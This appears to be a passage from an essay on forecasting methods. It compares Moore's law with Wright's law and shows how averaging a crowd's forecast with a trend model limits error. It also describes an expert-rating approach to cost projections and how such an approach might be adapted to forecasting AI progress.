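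Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. For example, if each doubling of production cuts costs by 20% and production doubles every two years, costs fall by 20% every two years. If production then slows to one doubling every four years, Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall every two years, while Wright's law predicts one every four. Similarly, a forecast that extends METR's time horizon by date will differ from one that ties it to compute if growth in compute slows.

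Averaging a crowd's forecast with a trend model's limits the error when either one is far off. Suppose the model predicts 256 and the crowd's median is 16. Averaging their logarithms with equal weight gives 64. If the trend holds, the average is two doublings too low and the crowd's median is four too low. If growth stops at 32, the average is one doubling too high and the model's forecast is three too high. The best weights depend on how often trends break, and too few AI questions have resolved to estimate that.

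Experts can also supply a part of the model that past data cannot. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for new technologies with little history. Instead of predicting costs, experts rated how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily, so this is weaker evidence than an accurate median would be.

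A comparable method for AI would use a model to calculate the compounding and ask experts about things they can observe, such as whether developers can grade a task automatically or whether a company has the money and electricity for its next data center. Asking experts for growth rates is riskier because the model compounds any error in the rates, as happened when Hadshar put the superforecasters' low rates into Epoch AI's model.
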